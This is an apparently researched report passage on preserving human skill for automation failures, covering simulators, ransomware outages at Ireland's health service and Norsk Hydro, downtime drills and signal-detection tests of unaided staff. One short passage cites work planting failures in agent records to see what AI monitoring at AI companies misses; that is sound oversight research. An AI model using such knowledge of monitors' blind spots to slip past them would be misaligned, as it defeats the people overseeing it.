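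Simulators have a large advantage over live work when the important cases are rare. Suppose a caseworker reviews software proposals on 40 claims a day, or about 8,800 a year, and one claim in 10,000 raises a particular difficult problem. She has about a 41 percent chance of seeing none in a year. Even if one appears, the software may have handled it correctly, so she could approve it without noticing that it was difficult. In a simulator, a trainer can give her three such claims in one morning, with the software off.

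A trainer can also let people fail in a simulation. On a live claim, a supervisor who sees a caseworker making a mistake has to step in before the claimant loses money, so the caseworker may never see where the mistake would have led. In a simulation, she can finish the decision, see the consequences and try again. All staff can also work on the same simulated claim, so they can be compared more fairly than on live work, where one person may have had easier claims.

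### An archive of old cases as a simulator

A benefits office could use a set of closed claims as its simulator. Staff would decide the claims again with the software off, using the same forms and rules as in live work. This should be much cheaper than simulating a reactor in a replica control room, and in some ways more realistic, because an old file contains the evidence a real caseworker had to weigh.

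It is hard to know the right answer to each practice claim. The original decision may have been wrong, and if the software proposed it, using it as the answer would teach caseworkers to repeat the software's mistakes. Decisions that a tribunal has upheld or overturned are more reliable, but they include few of the straightforward claims that nobody disputed. The office could ask two experienced caseworkers to decide each practice claim separately and explain their reasons, then drop any claim they could not agree on. If the office waits too long, it may no longer have anyone qualified to do this.

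Old files also reveal information that the original caseworker had to request. A closed claim may already contain a medical report, for example, when knowing to ask for it was part of the skill. A good exercise would reveal documents in the order they arrived, and only if the caseworker requested them. The office would also have to revise the answers whenever the law changed, just as a nuclear company has to keep its simulator consistent with its plant.

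Archives suit some professions better than others:

- **Radiologists** can reread old mammograms for which a biopsy or later screening has settled the diagnosis. The task is almost the same as live reading and takes under a minute per examination.
- **Developers** can restore a program to the state it was in just before someone fixed a fault, then find the fault without AI. This exercises debugging skill but does little for their understanding of the current version.
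- **Accountants** can recalculate an old client's depreciation and compare it with a verified report.
- **Endoscopists** can look for polyps in recorded procedures, but they cannot steer the camera. A recording shows only the parts of the bowel that another doctor chose to inspect.

Practice could take little time. If a benefits office copied the NRC's standard schedule, with 12 types of claim every year and another 15 every two years, each caseworker would decide about 20 practice claims a year. At an hour each, that is a little over 1 percent of her working time. This might be far too little practice, since reactor operators also work live shifts and the schedule comes with no evidence that it would suit claims. But even five times as much, about 100 hours a year, would take less time than many offices spend on approvals. A caseworker who spends two minutes on each of 40 proposals a day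 spends about 290 hours a year on them.

This makes simulation a serious alternative to required review, at least for preserving the ability to decide difficult claims. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly. A caseworker may put less effort into an archived practice claim than into a real one because no claimant is waiting for the money, or more if she knows her manager will see the score. Practice claims also leave out the pressure of a growing queue, and they can't show whether staff could open the files with the office's systems down. Testing that takes an exercise involving the whole organisation.

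## Hospitals and factories that lost their computer systems

Ireland's public health service and the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro each lost most of their computer systems to ransomware, software that criminals use to encrypt an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. Staff had no time to prepare, but both organisations kept part of their work going by hand. When only an AI service fails, as in the outages developers face, people can usually still open their files and send email. These larger failures make it easier to see what staff need besides skill.

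### Ireland's health service in 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) provides Ireland's public health services, with more than 130,000 staff and 54 acute hospitals. Early on 14 May 2021 it discovered a cyber attack and switched off all its IT systems to contain it. Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory and imaging systems, email and networked phones. According to *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE's board commissioned from the consulting firm PwC, 31 of the 54 hospitals cancelled at least some services that morning. Emergency care continued, but radiotherapy stopped at all five HSE centres.

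Doctors ordered laboratory tests on handwritten forms, which staff carried to the laboratory. Missing information was harder to work around. Staff at one hospital could not tell who had an appointment unless patients brought their letters. A surgeon phoned a family doctor to ask where a patient was, although the patient had already had the operation.

For *A resilient workforce* (2023), Moore, Khurshid and colleagues held focus groups with 36 staff four to five months after the attack. Backup systems held only basic patient data from the last 7 to 15 days, and this data soon became useless. Clinicians still knew how to treat patients but no longer had the treatment plans, so they had to reconstruct some very high-dose radiotherapy treatments from memory.

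Many staff had never recorded care on paper, so more experienced colleagues had to teach them. This is a case of never-skilling, though the younger staff lacked a method of keeping records, not necessarily any medical skill. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review from September 2026, reports that junior doctors elsewhere who had trained entirely on digital systems also struggled with paper, while older nurses seemed to find the change easier.

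Services that had never stopped using paper coped best. One community care staff member called the effect "negligible", and another said that without computers people had more time to sit and talk to residents. Maternity hospitals with electronic records could start new paper charts but could not see a patient's history. Their plans had assumed a short outage. PwC agreed that paper had helped, but took this as a sign of how much the health service needed to modernise.

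Nobody knows what share of normal care the HSE managed to provide because, according to PwC, there was a backlog of manual records and the attack's effects were difficult to separate from those of COVID-19. The attackers released a key for unlocking the files on 20 May, and by 14 June the HSE had restored about half of its applications. By 21 September, more than four months after the attack, it had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. PwC thinks recovery would very probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

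Staff made up for some of the lost capacity by working longer hours. One participant in the focus groups described working 16 hours or more a day and still waking at four in the morning, worrying about the team's decisions. Another said that after radiotherapy resumed, staff treated patients every weekend for several weeks to make up for missed sessions. *A National Cyberattack Affecting Radiation Therapy* reports that radiotherapy staff had no normal family life for the first two weeks. An organisation cannot count on such hours for long. Dublin's Mater Hospital, reporting on a separate IT failure in 2024, judged that it could not sustain its manual arrangements beyond one or two weeks.

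The HSE had rehearsed for extreme weather and infectious diseases, but it had assumed in its emergency plans that the computers would keep working. PwC found no evidence that the national crisis team had ever practised responding to a loss of critical systems. Some hospitals had continuity plans but no printed copies, so staff could not read the plans during the attack. Experience from earlier emergencies did help with coordination. The crisis team had met regularly during the pandemic, and it held its first meeting about the attack at 8:30 that morning.

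### Norsk Hydro in 2019

Hydro had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries when ransomware hit it on 19 March 2019. Hydro shut down its network links and servers. Adomaitis and Solsvik reported the next day, in *Nordic metals firm Hydro restoring systems after cyber attack* (2019), that several plants that turn aluminium ingots into components had stopped, while the Norwegian smelters were running largely by hand.

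The damage varied greatly between parts of the company. Hydro's *2019: Cyber-attack on Hydro* says that its Extruded Solutions business, which makes shaped aluminium parts, suffered most. The other business areas produced close to normal amounts, using manual procedures that took much more work. BTW Media, summarising the company's updates, gives these figures for the recovery:

| Date in 2019 | Production |
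|---|---|
| 27 March | Building Systems, part of Extruded Solutions, at about 20% of capacity |
| 28 March | Building Systems at 40–50%, other Extruded Solutions units at 80–85% |
| 5 April | Most operations near normal |
| 12 April | Normal or near normal, but only through extraordinary effort by staff |

Office work took longer to recover. On 5 April, when most production was near normal, reporting, billing and invoicing were still behind, according to Claims Journal (2019).

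The design of the factories' systems probably mattered at least as much to their survival as workers' memory of the old ways. In *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an interview published by Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, a Hydro employee explains that production was not directly connected to the company's shared IT platform. Most factories could therefore keep running, but not for long without customer lists and order books, because knowing how to make a part does not tell a worker who ordered it.

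BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* relays an account by Microsoft, which assisted with the recovery, that former employees familiar with the older processes came back to help. The article does not give their number, so their contribution cannot be measured. Such people also become harder to find over time. A company that automated a task 20 years ago may find few retired staff who remember it, and none who know its current products.

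### Five links in a chain

Both cases suggest thinking of fallback capacity as a chain, in which strengthening one link does little good if another has broken. The last column of the table is an inference about required review, since neither organisation tested it:

| Link | What happened in the two attacks | What routine review does for it |
|---|---|---|
| People who know how | Older Irish staff taught paper recording, and former Hydro employees returned | May preserve some skill if reviewers form their own judgment |
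| Enough of them | Irish staff worked very long days | Keeps some people employed on the task |
| The information they need | Hospitals lost patient histories, and Hydro's factories lost order books | Keeps reviewers familiar with current cases, but gives them no copy of the files |
| Working tools | Irish staff used personal phones, Gmail and WhatsApp | Nothing, because reviewers normally work in the same system |
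| Authority to cut the workload | The HSE told services to concentrate on emergency, urgent and time-critical care | Nothing |

Authority is the easiest part of a fallback plan to overlook. The HSE's instruction let hospitals postpone other work, but PwC found no clear prior agreement on who could decide what in a national crisis. Some hospitals and community services went against HSE guidance when they thought doing so was better for them. Moore's participants viewed local decisions more favourably, saying that the hierarchy had flattened and that the people doing the work often had the solution. These findings are compatible because a ward can sensibly redesign its own forms, but only a national body can decide which shared system to restore first.

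A week after the attack, the HSE also protected doctors, nurses and midwives by giving them clinical indemnity, which covers legal claims over treatment. They were treating patients with much less information than usual, and without indemnity some might have been reluctant to take the risk.

### Twenty caseworkers and 10,000 claims

A simple calculation shows why numbers can matter more than skill. Suppose that a benefits office uses software to decide 10,000 simple claims a day. It still has 20 skilled caseworkers, who can each decide 40 claims a day by hand, or one every 12 minutes. If the software fails, they can decide:

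20 × 40 = 800 claims a day, or 8% of the load

The office would need 250 caseworkers to keep up. With only 20, an outage of 15 working days would leave 138,000 claims undecided. More practice would barely change this. If training made each caseworker a quarter faster, the team would decide 1,000 claims a day, or 10 percent of those coming in.

Reducing the workload would help far more. If 500 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, the 20 caseworkers can decide all of those and 300 others. The office could also extend existing payments for a month without reviewing each renewal. But someone must have the authority to order this, and staff need a way to find the urgent claims without the software. If the software normally sorts the claims, caseworkers might spend much of their day looking for the urgent ones.

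Apart from any effect on skill, required review can increase fallback capacity by keeping more people on the payroll. If the same 20 caseworkers had to approve all 10,000 proposals, they would have less than a minute for each and would almost inevitably rubber-stamp them. To spend two minutes on each proposal, the office would need 42 caseworkers. In an outage, those 42 could decide 1,680 claims a day, or about 17 percent, provided that they could still do the work unaided. That is roughly double what the original 20 could decide.

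That benefit is real, but routine review is an expensive way to get it. The office could instead train people who normally do other work, such as answering claimants' questions, to decide claims when the software fails. It would still have to keep them in practice and make sure their usual work could wait.

### Downtime drills and planned switch-offs

Hospitals prepare for electronic health record outages with downtime drills, in which staff practise registering patients, ordering tests and prescribing drugs without the usual system. Some also use planned maintenance to try out their backup procedures. A downtime drill can test things that individual simulator training can't, such as whether printed forms are available and whether the pharmacy can read them.

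*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill at a South Korean hospital in July 2024. Sixty staff in a computer room guided seven simulated patients through a virtual copy of the hospital, from registration to payment, without the main ordering system or electronic records. They completed all seven cases in 25 to 47 minutes each and made no billing errors.

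This exercise was a good test of whether the departments could work together, and it exposed problems with user permissions and the classification of prescriptions. But staff had received two training sessions beforehand, and the scenario assumed that the network and internal messaging still worked, whereas in Ireland both were lost. The exercise also had 60 people handle seven outpatients, while the hospital sees about 3,500 a day, so it barely tested whether staff could handle the usual number of patients.

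*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes how a hospital with 1,936 inpatients switched off its main system for about 90 minutes to upgrade it. Staff used an emergency prescription system and took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete each prescription. The hospital had told every department in advance and chosen 2 a.m., when it was quiet. Staff issued only 22 prescriptions, so the switch-off showed that the emergency system worked, but not that it could handle the demand of a busy Monday morning.

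### What European law requires of banks

Finance has stricter rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. At least once a year, most of these firms must test their plans for keeping computer-dependent services running, and the tests must include cyberattacks and switching to backup systems. Regulators also require selected firms to have testers imitate real attacks on their live systems at least every three years.

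DORA also requires a firm that relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function to document an exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. The plan must show how the firm would move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house. AccComp would have benefited from such a plan, since a trial run of its new system might have revealed that nobody was allocating the depreciation differences.

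But an exit plan need not preserve anyone's ability to do the work by hand. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications could plan to switch to a second AI supplier, and its loan officers might never assess an application themselves. This may well be the right choice for a bank that gets 10,000 applications a day, because it couldn't afford enough loan officers to replace the software. As with a developer's second model, the plan would fail if both suppliers went down together.

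### Do drills help in a real outage?

There is little direct evidence that drills improve performance when systems really fail. Bae and colleagues measured how well people did in the exercise itself. *Assessment of the effectiveness of hospital external disaster functional drills*, a pilot study from Saudi Arabia, concludes that drills can improve a hospital team's knowledge and performance, and recommends holding them often, for example twice a year. However, the study concerned disasters outside the hospital, and its results came from simulations.

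Reports of real outages are encouraging about planning, which is easier to observe than the effect of practice. *Lessons learnt implementing a business continuity plan in critical care* (Lalmahomed, West and colleagues, 2019) describes an unplanned eight-hour computer failure in a London intensive care unit. The unit had prepared charts that staff could open offline or print from designated computers, and staff could follow its plan to switch to paper and back in an orderly way. But the hospital had no general plan, so staff took longer to work out whether the network or the server had failed. Without a similar unit for comparison, we can't tell how much the preparation helped.

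The Irish attack could have provided a better comparison, because it hit dozens of hospitals on the same morning. PwC found that some sites had more advanced training and exercises than others. If the records had been good enough, researchers could have checked whether those sites cancelled fewer appointments or made fewer errors, after allowing for how much each site relied on computers.

Many exercises are poor preparation because they are announced, which gives people time to print lists, bring in extra staff and finish urgent work. They could do none of this in a sudden outage. Unannounced exercises are possible even in health care. In New York, people posing as patients with infectious diseases visited community health centres without notice. *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases* reports that staff received the drills well and about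 95 percent of participants found them plausible.

Short exercises are easier to defend. Bae and colleagues cite an analysis of 39 IT failures that disrupted emergency care in Dutch hospitals over 20 years. Hospitals resolved 36 of them within hours, so a drill lasting a few hours resembles most of these failures. But it cannot reveal the problems of an outage's second week, when backup data is out of date, staff are exhausted and paper records have piled up for someone to type in later. An organisation can rehearse some of this without staying offline for two weeks by starting a drill with two-week-old data and an artificial backlog.

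Discussion exercises, in which managers explain what they would do, are the cheapest kind and don't interrupt work. They can clarify who has authority to postpone cases. But a manager can say "we would phone everyone" without discovering that the phone list is stored on the network. PwC found hospitals with no call lists, no printed continuity plans and no alternative means of communication, and concluded that rigorous testing could have revealed these gaps. The benefits office could find similar gaps by switching off its software for a day without notice while claims arrive at the normal rate. A supervisor would be ready to restore the software if an urgent payment were at risk.

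## Measuring whether staff could still do the job

If the benefits office switched off its software for a day, it would learn whether staff could open the files and reach one another, but it could count their wrong decisions only if somebody already knew the right answers. Few organisations seem to have checked how well their staff work without software. AccComp never tested its accountants without theirs, and the FAA could not say how often pilots flew by hand.

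### Why ordinary records mislead

Nearly all the figures an office usually has about its automated work measure the combined performance of staff and software. If 98 percent of decisions are right, the caseworkers may be very good, or the software may be very good and the caseworkers may have stopped checking its work. AccComp's tax reports were almost always correct while its accountants were losing the ability to produce them.

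Hours of review are no better as a measure, because a caseworker can have proposals open on her screen for hours without forming a view of them.

Overrides look more promising, because a caseworker who rejects a proposal has at least disagreed with it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, suggests comparing how often people override a machine with how often it is known to be wrong. Someone who never overrides a system that makes mistakes is not really reviewing it. But a matching rate is weak evidence of competence. If the software is wrong on 2 percent of the 8,800 proposals a caseworker sees in a year, it makes 176 errors. A caseworker who overrides 176 proposals may have caught every error or overturned 176 sound decisions. She also saw the software's answer each time, so her overrides don't show whether she could have decided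 the cases without it. The paper therefore lists a separate indicator for competence, the share of planted faults that a reviewer catches unaided.

Tracking errors discovered later has a similar gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI-generated work, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects turned up afterwards. Such a record could show that review is letting defects through, but not whether the reviewers would have found them without AI.

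Research has not filled the gap. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. At the AI companies, AI systems do most of the monitoring of AI agents and pass a tiny share of cases to people. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues report that their organisation, Apollo Research, has planted failures in real agent records to see what monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. They know of no similar published test of the people who review the cases those systems pass on.

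### A protocol in seven steps

Gan and Gan, whose model explains why an organisation might let skill go, also propose a way to measure how much is left. Applied to the benefits office, it would run like this:

1. Name the error that staff must catch, and by when. "Spot mistakes" is too vague to test, but "notice within a day that a proposal has counted the same income twice" is not.
2. List the evidence that remains when the software is gone. Staff may still have the claim file but not the service that checks it against tax records. A backup program is little help if it uses the same outdated rate table as the caseworkers.
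3. Test the same people with and without the software, on new cases to which independent experts have settled the answers. If the likeliest failure is that claims have changed since the developers built the software, the test should include unfamiliar claims.
4. Count false alarms as well as misses, because a caseworker who rejects everything will catch every error. Record how long each decision takes, too.
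5. Repeat comparable tests after intervals of different lengths.
6. Record the practice that each person actually had in between. Job titles and course attendance are poor substitutes.
7. Find out how long it takes to train someone to the required standard, and how much training is already under way.

Gan and Gan describe these as proposed assessment questions, "not a validated checklist", and no organisation appears to have tried the whole sequence in the field. But psychologists have long used the statistics in step 4, and nuclear regulators already require periodic tests on simulated faults.

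### Turning hits and false alarms into one number

A caseworker who checks a proposal can be right in two ways and wrong in two. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the same four outcomes for airport security officers:

| | Proposal is wrong | Proposal is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker flags it | Hit | False alarm |
| Caseworker approves it | Miss | Correct approval |

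Her hit rate is the share of wrong proposals that she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that she flags. She can raise the first at any time by being more suspicious, but the second will rise with it. Gan and Gan use a standard index that separates her ability to tell the two kinds of proposal apart from her general readiness to object:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

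Suppose each proposal makes her suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound proposals follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of wrong ones follows a second bell curve of the same width, centred higher on the scale. She flags any proposal that falls above her cut-off. The index d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations. If she lowers her cut-off, she gets more hits and more false alarms, but d′ stays the same because the peaks don't move. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and she is guessing.

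The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. It gives the point that has that share of the curve below it, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. In Gan and Gan's main example, staff without their software catch 50 percent of errors and flag 5 percent of sound work:

d′ = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645

Suppose the organisation sets a detection floor of 90 percent, meaning that staff must be able to catch at least that share of errors even while the software is missing. At the same rate of false alarms, they would need:

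d′ = 1.282 − (−1.645) = 2.927 (2.926 before rounding)

Ranking caseworkers by d′ can reverse a ranking based on hits alone. A caseworker who catches 80 percent of errors but flags 30 percent of sound proposals has a d′ of about 1.37. A colleague who catches 60 percent of errors but flags 5 percent of sound proposals scores 1.90, so she is better at telling sound proposals from faulty ones. If she were willing to flag 30 percent of sound proposals too, she would catch about 91 percent of errors.

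During an outage, an office can catch more errors by having staff flag work more readily. With a d′ of 1.645, staff who accept false alarms on 20 percent of sound work instead of 5 percent will catch 79 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. But someone must recheck everything they flag, and the office has the fewest people to spare during an outage.

### What the software adds, and what people ignore

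In Gan and Gan's model, evidence from independent sources adds up in units of d′², so squaring d′ separates the staff's contribution from the software's. In their example, staff working alone have a d′ of 1.645, which squares to 2.71. With the software they catch 91.1 percent of errors, for a d′ of 2.993 and a square of 8.96, so the software adds 6.25. People with no special training would reach 0.25, so the staff's expertise accounts for the other 2.46 of their 2.71. To meet a floor of 90 percent without the software, that expertise would have to contribute 8.31, about 3.4 times as much as it does now.

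The office should also test the software alone on the same cases. If it scores 6.25 alone and raises the staff's score by 6.25, they are making full use of it. If it raises their score by less, either it detects the same clues they do or they are using it badly, for instance by deferring to it. If staff with the software score no higher than the software alone, their review is adding nothing, whatever their skill, as would happen if they were rubber-stamping its output. The comparison works properly only if the software gives a graded score, because a plain pass or fail discards some of its evidence.

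Retesting the software on recent cases can also uncover a silent failure, since a drop in its d′ would show that it has become worse at this work.

This works only if the two bell curves have about the same width. When they don't, Gan and Gan recommend a different index. They also warn that some tools help skilled people more than unskilled ones. The software's contribution then rises with a person's own score, and the simple addition is no longer valid.

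### Why a small loss is hard to see

A test of 100 wrong and 100 sound cases would estimate a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. With false alarms held at 5 percent, a measured detection rate of 50 percent would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 30 to 70 percent. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra sound cases help so much because people raise few false alarms, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably.

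The smaller test can show that an office is far below a 90 percent floor, but it cannot show a gradual decline. Gan and Gan's example assumes that staff lose 15 percent of their expertise in each period without practice, which is 0.37 in units of d′². The test's standard error is about 0.8 in the same units, more than twice the loss. A loss of that size would lower detection from 50 to about 45 percent, and the test would probably miss it.

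One person would have to judge around 7,500 wrong and 7,500 sound cases in each of two tests to have the standard 80 percent chance of detecting that loss. Pooling people's results is more practical. If all 20 caseworkers took the 200-case test twice, the office could expect to detect an average loss of about 0.7, slightly more than two periods' worth. But at 12 minutes a claim, each test would take a caseworker 40 hours. A radiologist who needs half a minute per mammogram could finish 200 in under two hours, so this kind of measurement is much better suited to professions where each case takes little time.

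To estimate how quickly skill fades, Gan and Gan relate each score to the one before:

y(next) = q × y(now) + u

Here y is a person's unaided d′² beyond the untrained baseline, q is the share of y that remains after the interval, and u is what practice and training have added. If y drops from 2.46 to 2.09 over an interval with no practice, q is 0.85. With enough repeated tests and good records of practice, an office could estimate q and how much an hour of each activity adds to u, including whether approving proposals adds anything.

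Someone who was lucky in the first test will tend to score lower in the second without having lost any skill, which complicates the estimate. Gan and Gan would score the two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for luck in the other.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An office that knows its detection floor, its rate of loss and its training time can work out how much skill it needs on the day the software fails. In Gan and Gan's retraining example, an office needs a capability of 1, loses 10 percent in each period and waits four periods for new training to help. Its existing staff must therefore cope alone at the start and for three more periods:

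| Capability | At the start | After 1 period | After 2 periods | After 3 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at 1 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 |
| Starting at 1.372 | 1.372 | 1.235 | 1.111 | 1.000 |

The required starting level is 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.372. In general, if a share q survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting level must be the office's requirement divided by q^(L−1).

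The reserve is measured in squared d′, so a 37 percent reserve does not mean catching 37 percent more errors. If staff had to be able to catch 90 percent of errors just before the new training took effect, they would need to catch about 96 percent on the first day. If the minimum were 50 percent, they would need to start at about 60 percent.

Training already under way reduces the reserve an office needs. If earlier courses add 0.1 of capability in each period, they exactly replace the loss from a starting level of 1, and the office needs nothing extra. Working by hand during the outage may also restore skill, as it eventually did at AccComp. Benefits caseworkers who decide claims all day while the software is down would probably improve, so the calculation probably overstates the reserve their office needs. It fits better where staff only check occasional cases, or where experienced people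 leave during a long interruption, since departures also count as lost capability.

Gan and Gan suggest that an office could follow the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test and a supervised return for anyone who falls short. The reactor rules set the minimum as a number of hours, but the office would derive its own from its detection floor.

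A proposed field study would test whether automation causes the loss of skill by giving teams a checking tool in random order. Researchers would test everyone before the tool arrived, then periodically take it away and test them again. They would compare the results with those of teams still waiting for the tool. They would also randomly assign extra training or none, to test whether training prevents the decline. This design would answer some objections to the Polish colonoscopy study.

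### Fictional threats in real luggage

Most errors are rare at a good office, so testers have to supply some. A seeded case is a case with a known answer that testers place among real work or in a test. Pistillo and colleagues note that clinical laboratories in the United States must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. Airports have done something similar for decades on a much larger scale.

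Security officers who watch luggage pass through an X-ray machine almost never see a bomb. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and an officer who misses a bomb may never find out. With threat image projection, the machine occasionally adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag. The officer presses a button if she suspects something. The machine immediately shows her whether the threat was a projected image, and if so she examines the bag again without the image. It also records any projected threat she misses.

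*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 officers at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. About 100 projections per officer were usually enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. That is adequate for comparing groups, but the researchers recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 projections per officer, depending on the half-year.

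The number of projections needed grew because officers' scores improved. When nearly all officers find nearly all the projected threats, the remaining differences between their scores are mostly luck. By the last half-year, more than half of the officers had not seen enough projections for even the lower standard. Scores may have improved because officers got better at their job, or because they came to recognize the images, since the airport had to replace only about a tenth of them each year. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had already recommended using large, representative image libraries and pooling results.

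The projection scores are some guide to how well officers detect real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. An officer's odds of finding the item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation of the projection score. But officers found only 79 percent of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for the projected ones, so a projection score should not be read as the share of real threats an officer would catch.

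Unrealistic images explain part of the difference. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers judged 34 percent of a sample of images to look wrong in some way, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying openly on top of a purse. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) measured the effect of such flaws. Threats at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but they appeared in only about one image in six. Without them, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7. The larger danger is that officers learn to look for odd angles instead of learning to recognize threats.

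Another problem was that the airport's system counted hits but not false alarms, and d′ requires both. It did not count false alarms because officers reject many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the records did not separate these rejections from mistaken suspicions. Some systems avoid this problem by inserting complete images of prepared bags, including harmless ones. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims, some with wrong proposals and some with sound ones. This would affect no real claimants, and the office could check beforehand that each claim looked convincing.

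Seeding live work with test cases can reveal problems that a test in a quiet room would miss. CASRA (2018), a research centre in Zurich, describes a study of projection data in which busy officers began to miss more threats after only ten minutes, and their detection declined faster as the shift went on.

It is less certain whether projections also keep officers in practice. They supply rare cases and immediate feedback, which is good reason to expect some benefit. But Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without projections, and the rise in scores could have other explanations.

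### When testing lapses

Testing programmes also need maintenance. *Aviation Security*, the US Government Accountability Office's 2016 examination of airport screening, describes problems with three kinds of test in use at the same time: annual examinations away from passengers, projected threat images and covert tests.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening, turned off projection on some new X-ray machines for an extended period because the software was incompatible. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14 percent of airports sent in no projection results. GAO later recorded its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

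When a contractor repeated covert tests at 40 airports, officers did worse than they had when local staff ran the tests, probably because they had recognised some of the local testers. Pistillo and colleagues expect the same problem with planted flaws at AI companies, since reviewers who suspect a test behave differently.

Pass rates in the annual examination rose in 2015 after the TSA split it into quarterly parts and allowed up to two practice runs before the scored attempt at practical tasks. They had dipped years earlier when TSA staff took over the marking from a contractor and applied the standards more strictly. Neither change may have had anything to do with officers' skill. To measure decline, an office has to change the cases each year but keep the test and the marking the same.

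### Choosing between the tests

The benefits office could plant wrong proposals in the daily queue, test staff on closed claims, or switch off the software for a while:

| Test | Cost | Realism | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases in live work | Little staff time, but a constant supply of convincing cases | Normal fatigue, pace and distractions, unless the cases look artificial | A planted error that nobody catches could take effect |
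| Archive test | Days of staff time, plus experts to settle the answers | Real evidence, but no queue, and staff know it is a test | Almost none to the public |
| Planned switch-off | Delayed or lost output | Real claims, tools and workload | Real people may wait longer or get worse decisions |

Seeding is the easiest of these methods to run every day. At the airport's rate of 2.9 percent, a caseworker who reviews 40 proposals a day would see about 255 planted ones a year and spend around eight and a half hours on them. But the software is still running, so a planted error mainly tests whether she reads its proposals critically. A low score could mean automation bias in someone who would decide claims well alone. To test unaided skill, the office would have to hide the proposal on the seeded claims and let her decide from the file. It would also need a reliable way to remove planted cases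 before any money moved. Developers would similarly need to ensure that a deliberately faulty change could never reach customers.

Archive tests give the best estimate of d′, because the office controls the mix of cases and knows all the answers. The office can also directly compare how staff perform with and without the software. But staff know about these tests in advance, as they do with reactor drills, so they may do better than they would in a real outage.

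A switch-off tests the whole organisation, including whether it has enough people. It causes the most delay if the software is turned off for all claims at once, since the office with 20 caseworkers would end the day with 9,200 undecided claims. The office could instead hide the software's proposals on a small random sample of claims, as the Polish centres did by date, and have a second experienced caseworker decide the same claims independently. That would limit the delay but would not test how staff cope with the full load. A switch-off also produces the least certain scores, because nobody knows which errors staff missed unless someone re-examines the work.

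The archive test is the sensible place to start for an office that has never measured its staff's skills. It puts no claimant at risk, and a poor result is informative because the conditions are favourable. Caseworkers who can't find double-counted income in a quiet room, when they know some of the claims contain errors, are unlikely to find it during an outage. A good result is less conclusive, but it would justify the expense of testing them under live conditions.

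## What keeping people in practice costs in accuracy

An archive test might show that the office's caseworkers can still decide claims alone but make more mistakes than the software. If so, they are more likely than the software to get a live claim wrong when they decide it for practice. Required review can also add errors when reviewers overrule the software's correct proposals.

### Worse together than the AI alone

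*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

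One team in the analysis had used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust themselves over the AI. People who could barely spot a fake review presumably couldn't tell, so some of their corrections made the results worse. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision, as a caseworker does under required review.

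People can also lose accuracy by giving the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and found that the predictions did not help on average. In the revised version (2026), the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the 227 radiologists when both were judged against a panel of five specialists. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, but not far enough. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they had just examined. Confident predictions that nothing was wrong made the radiologists more accurate, uncertain predictions made them less accurate, and the two effects cancelled out.

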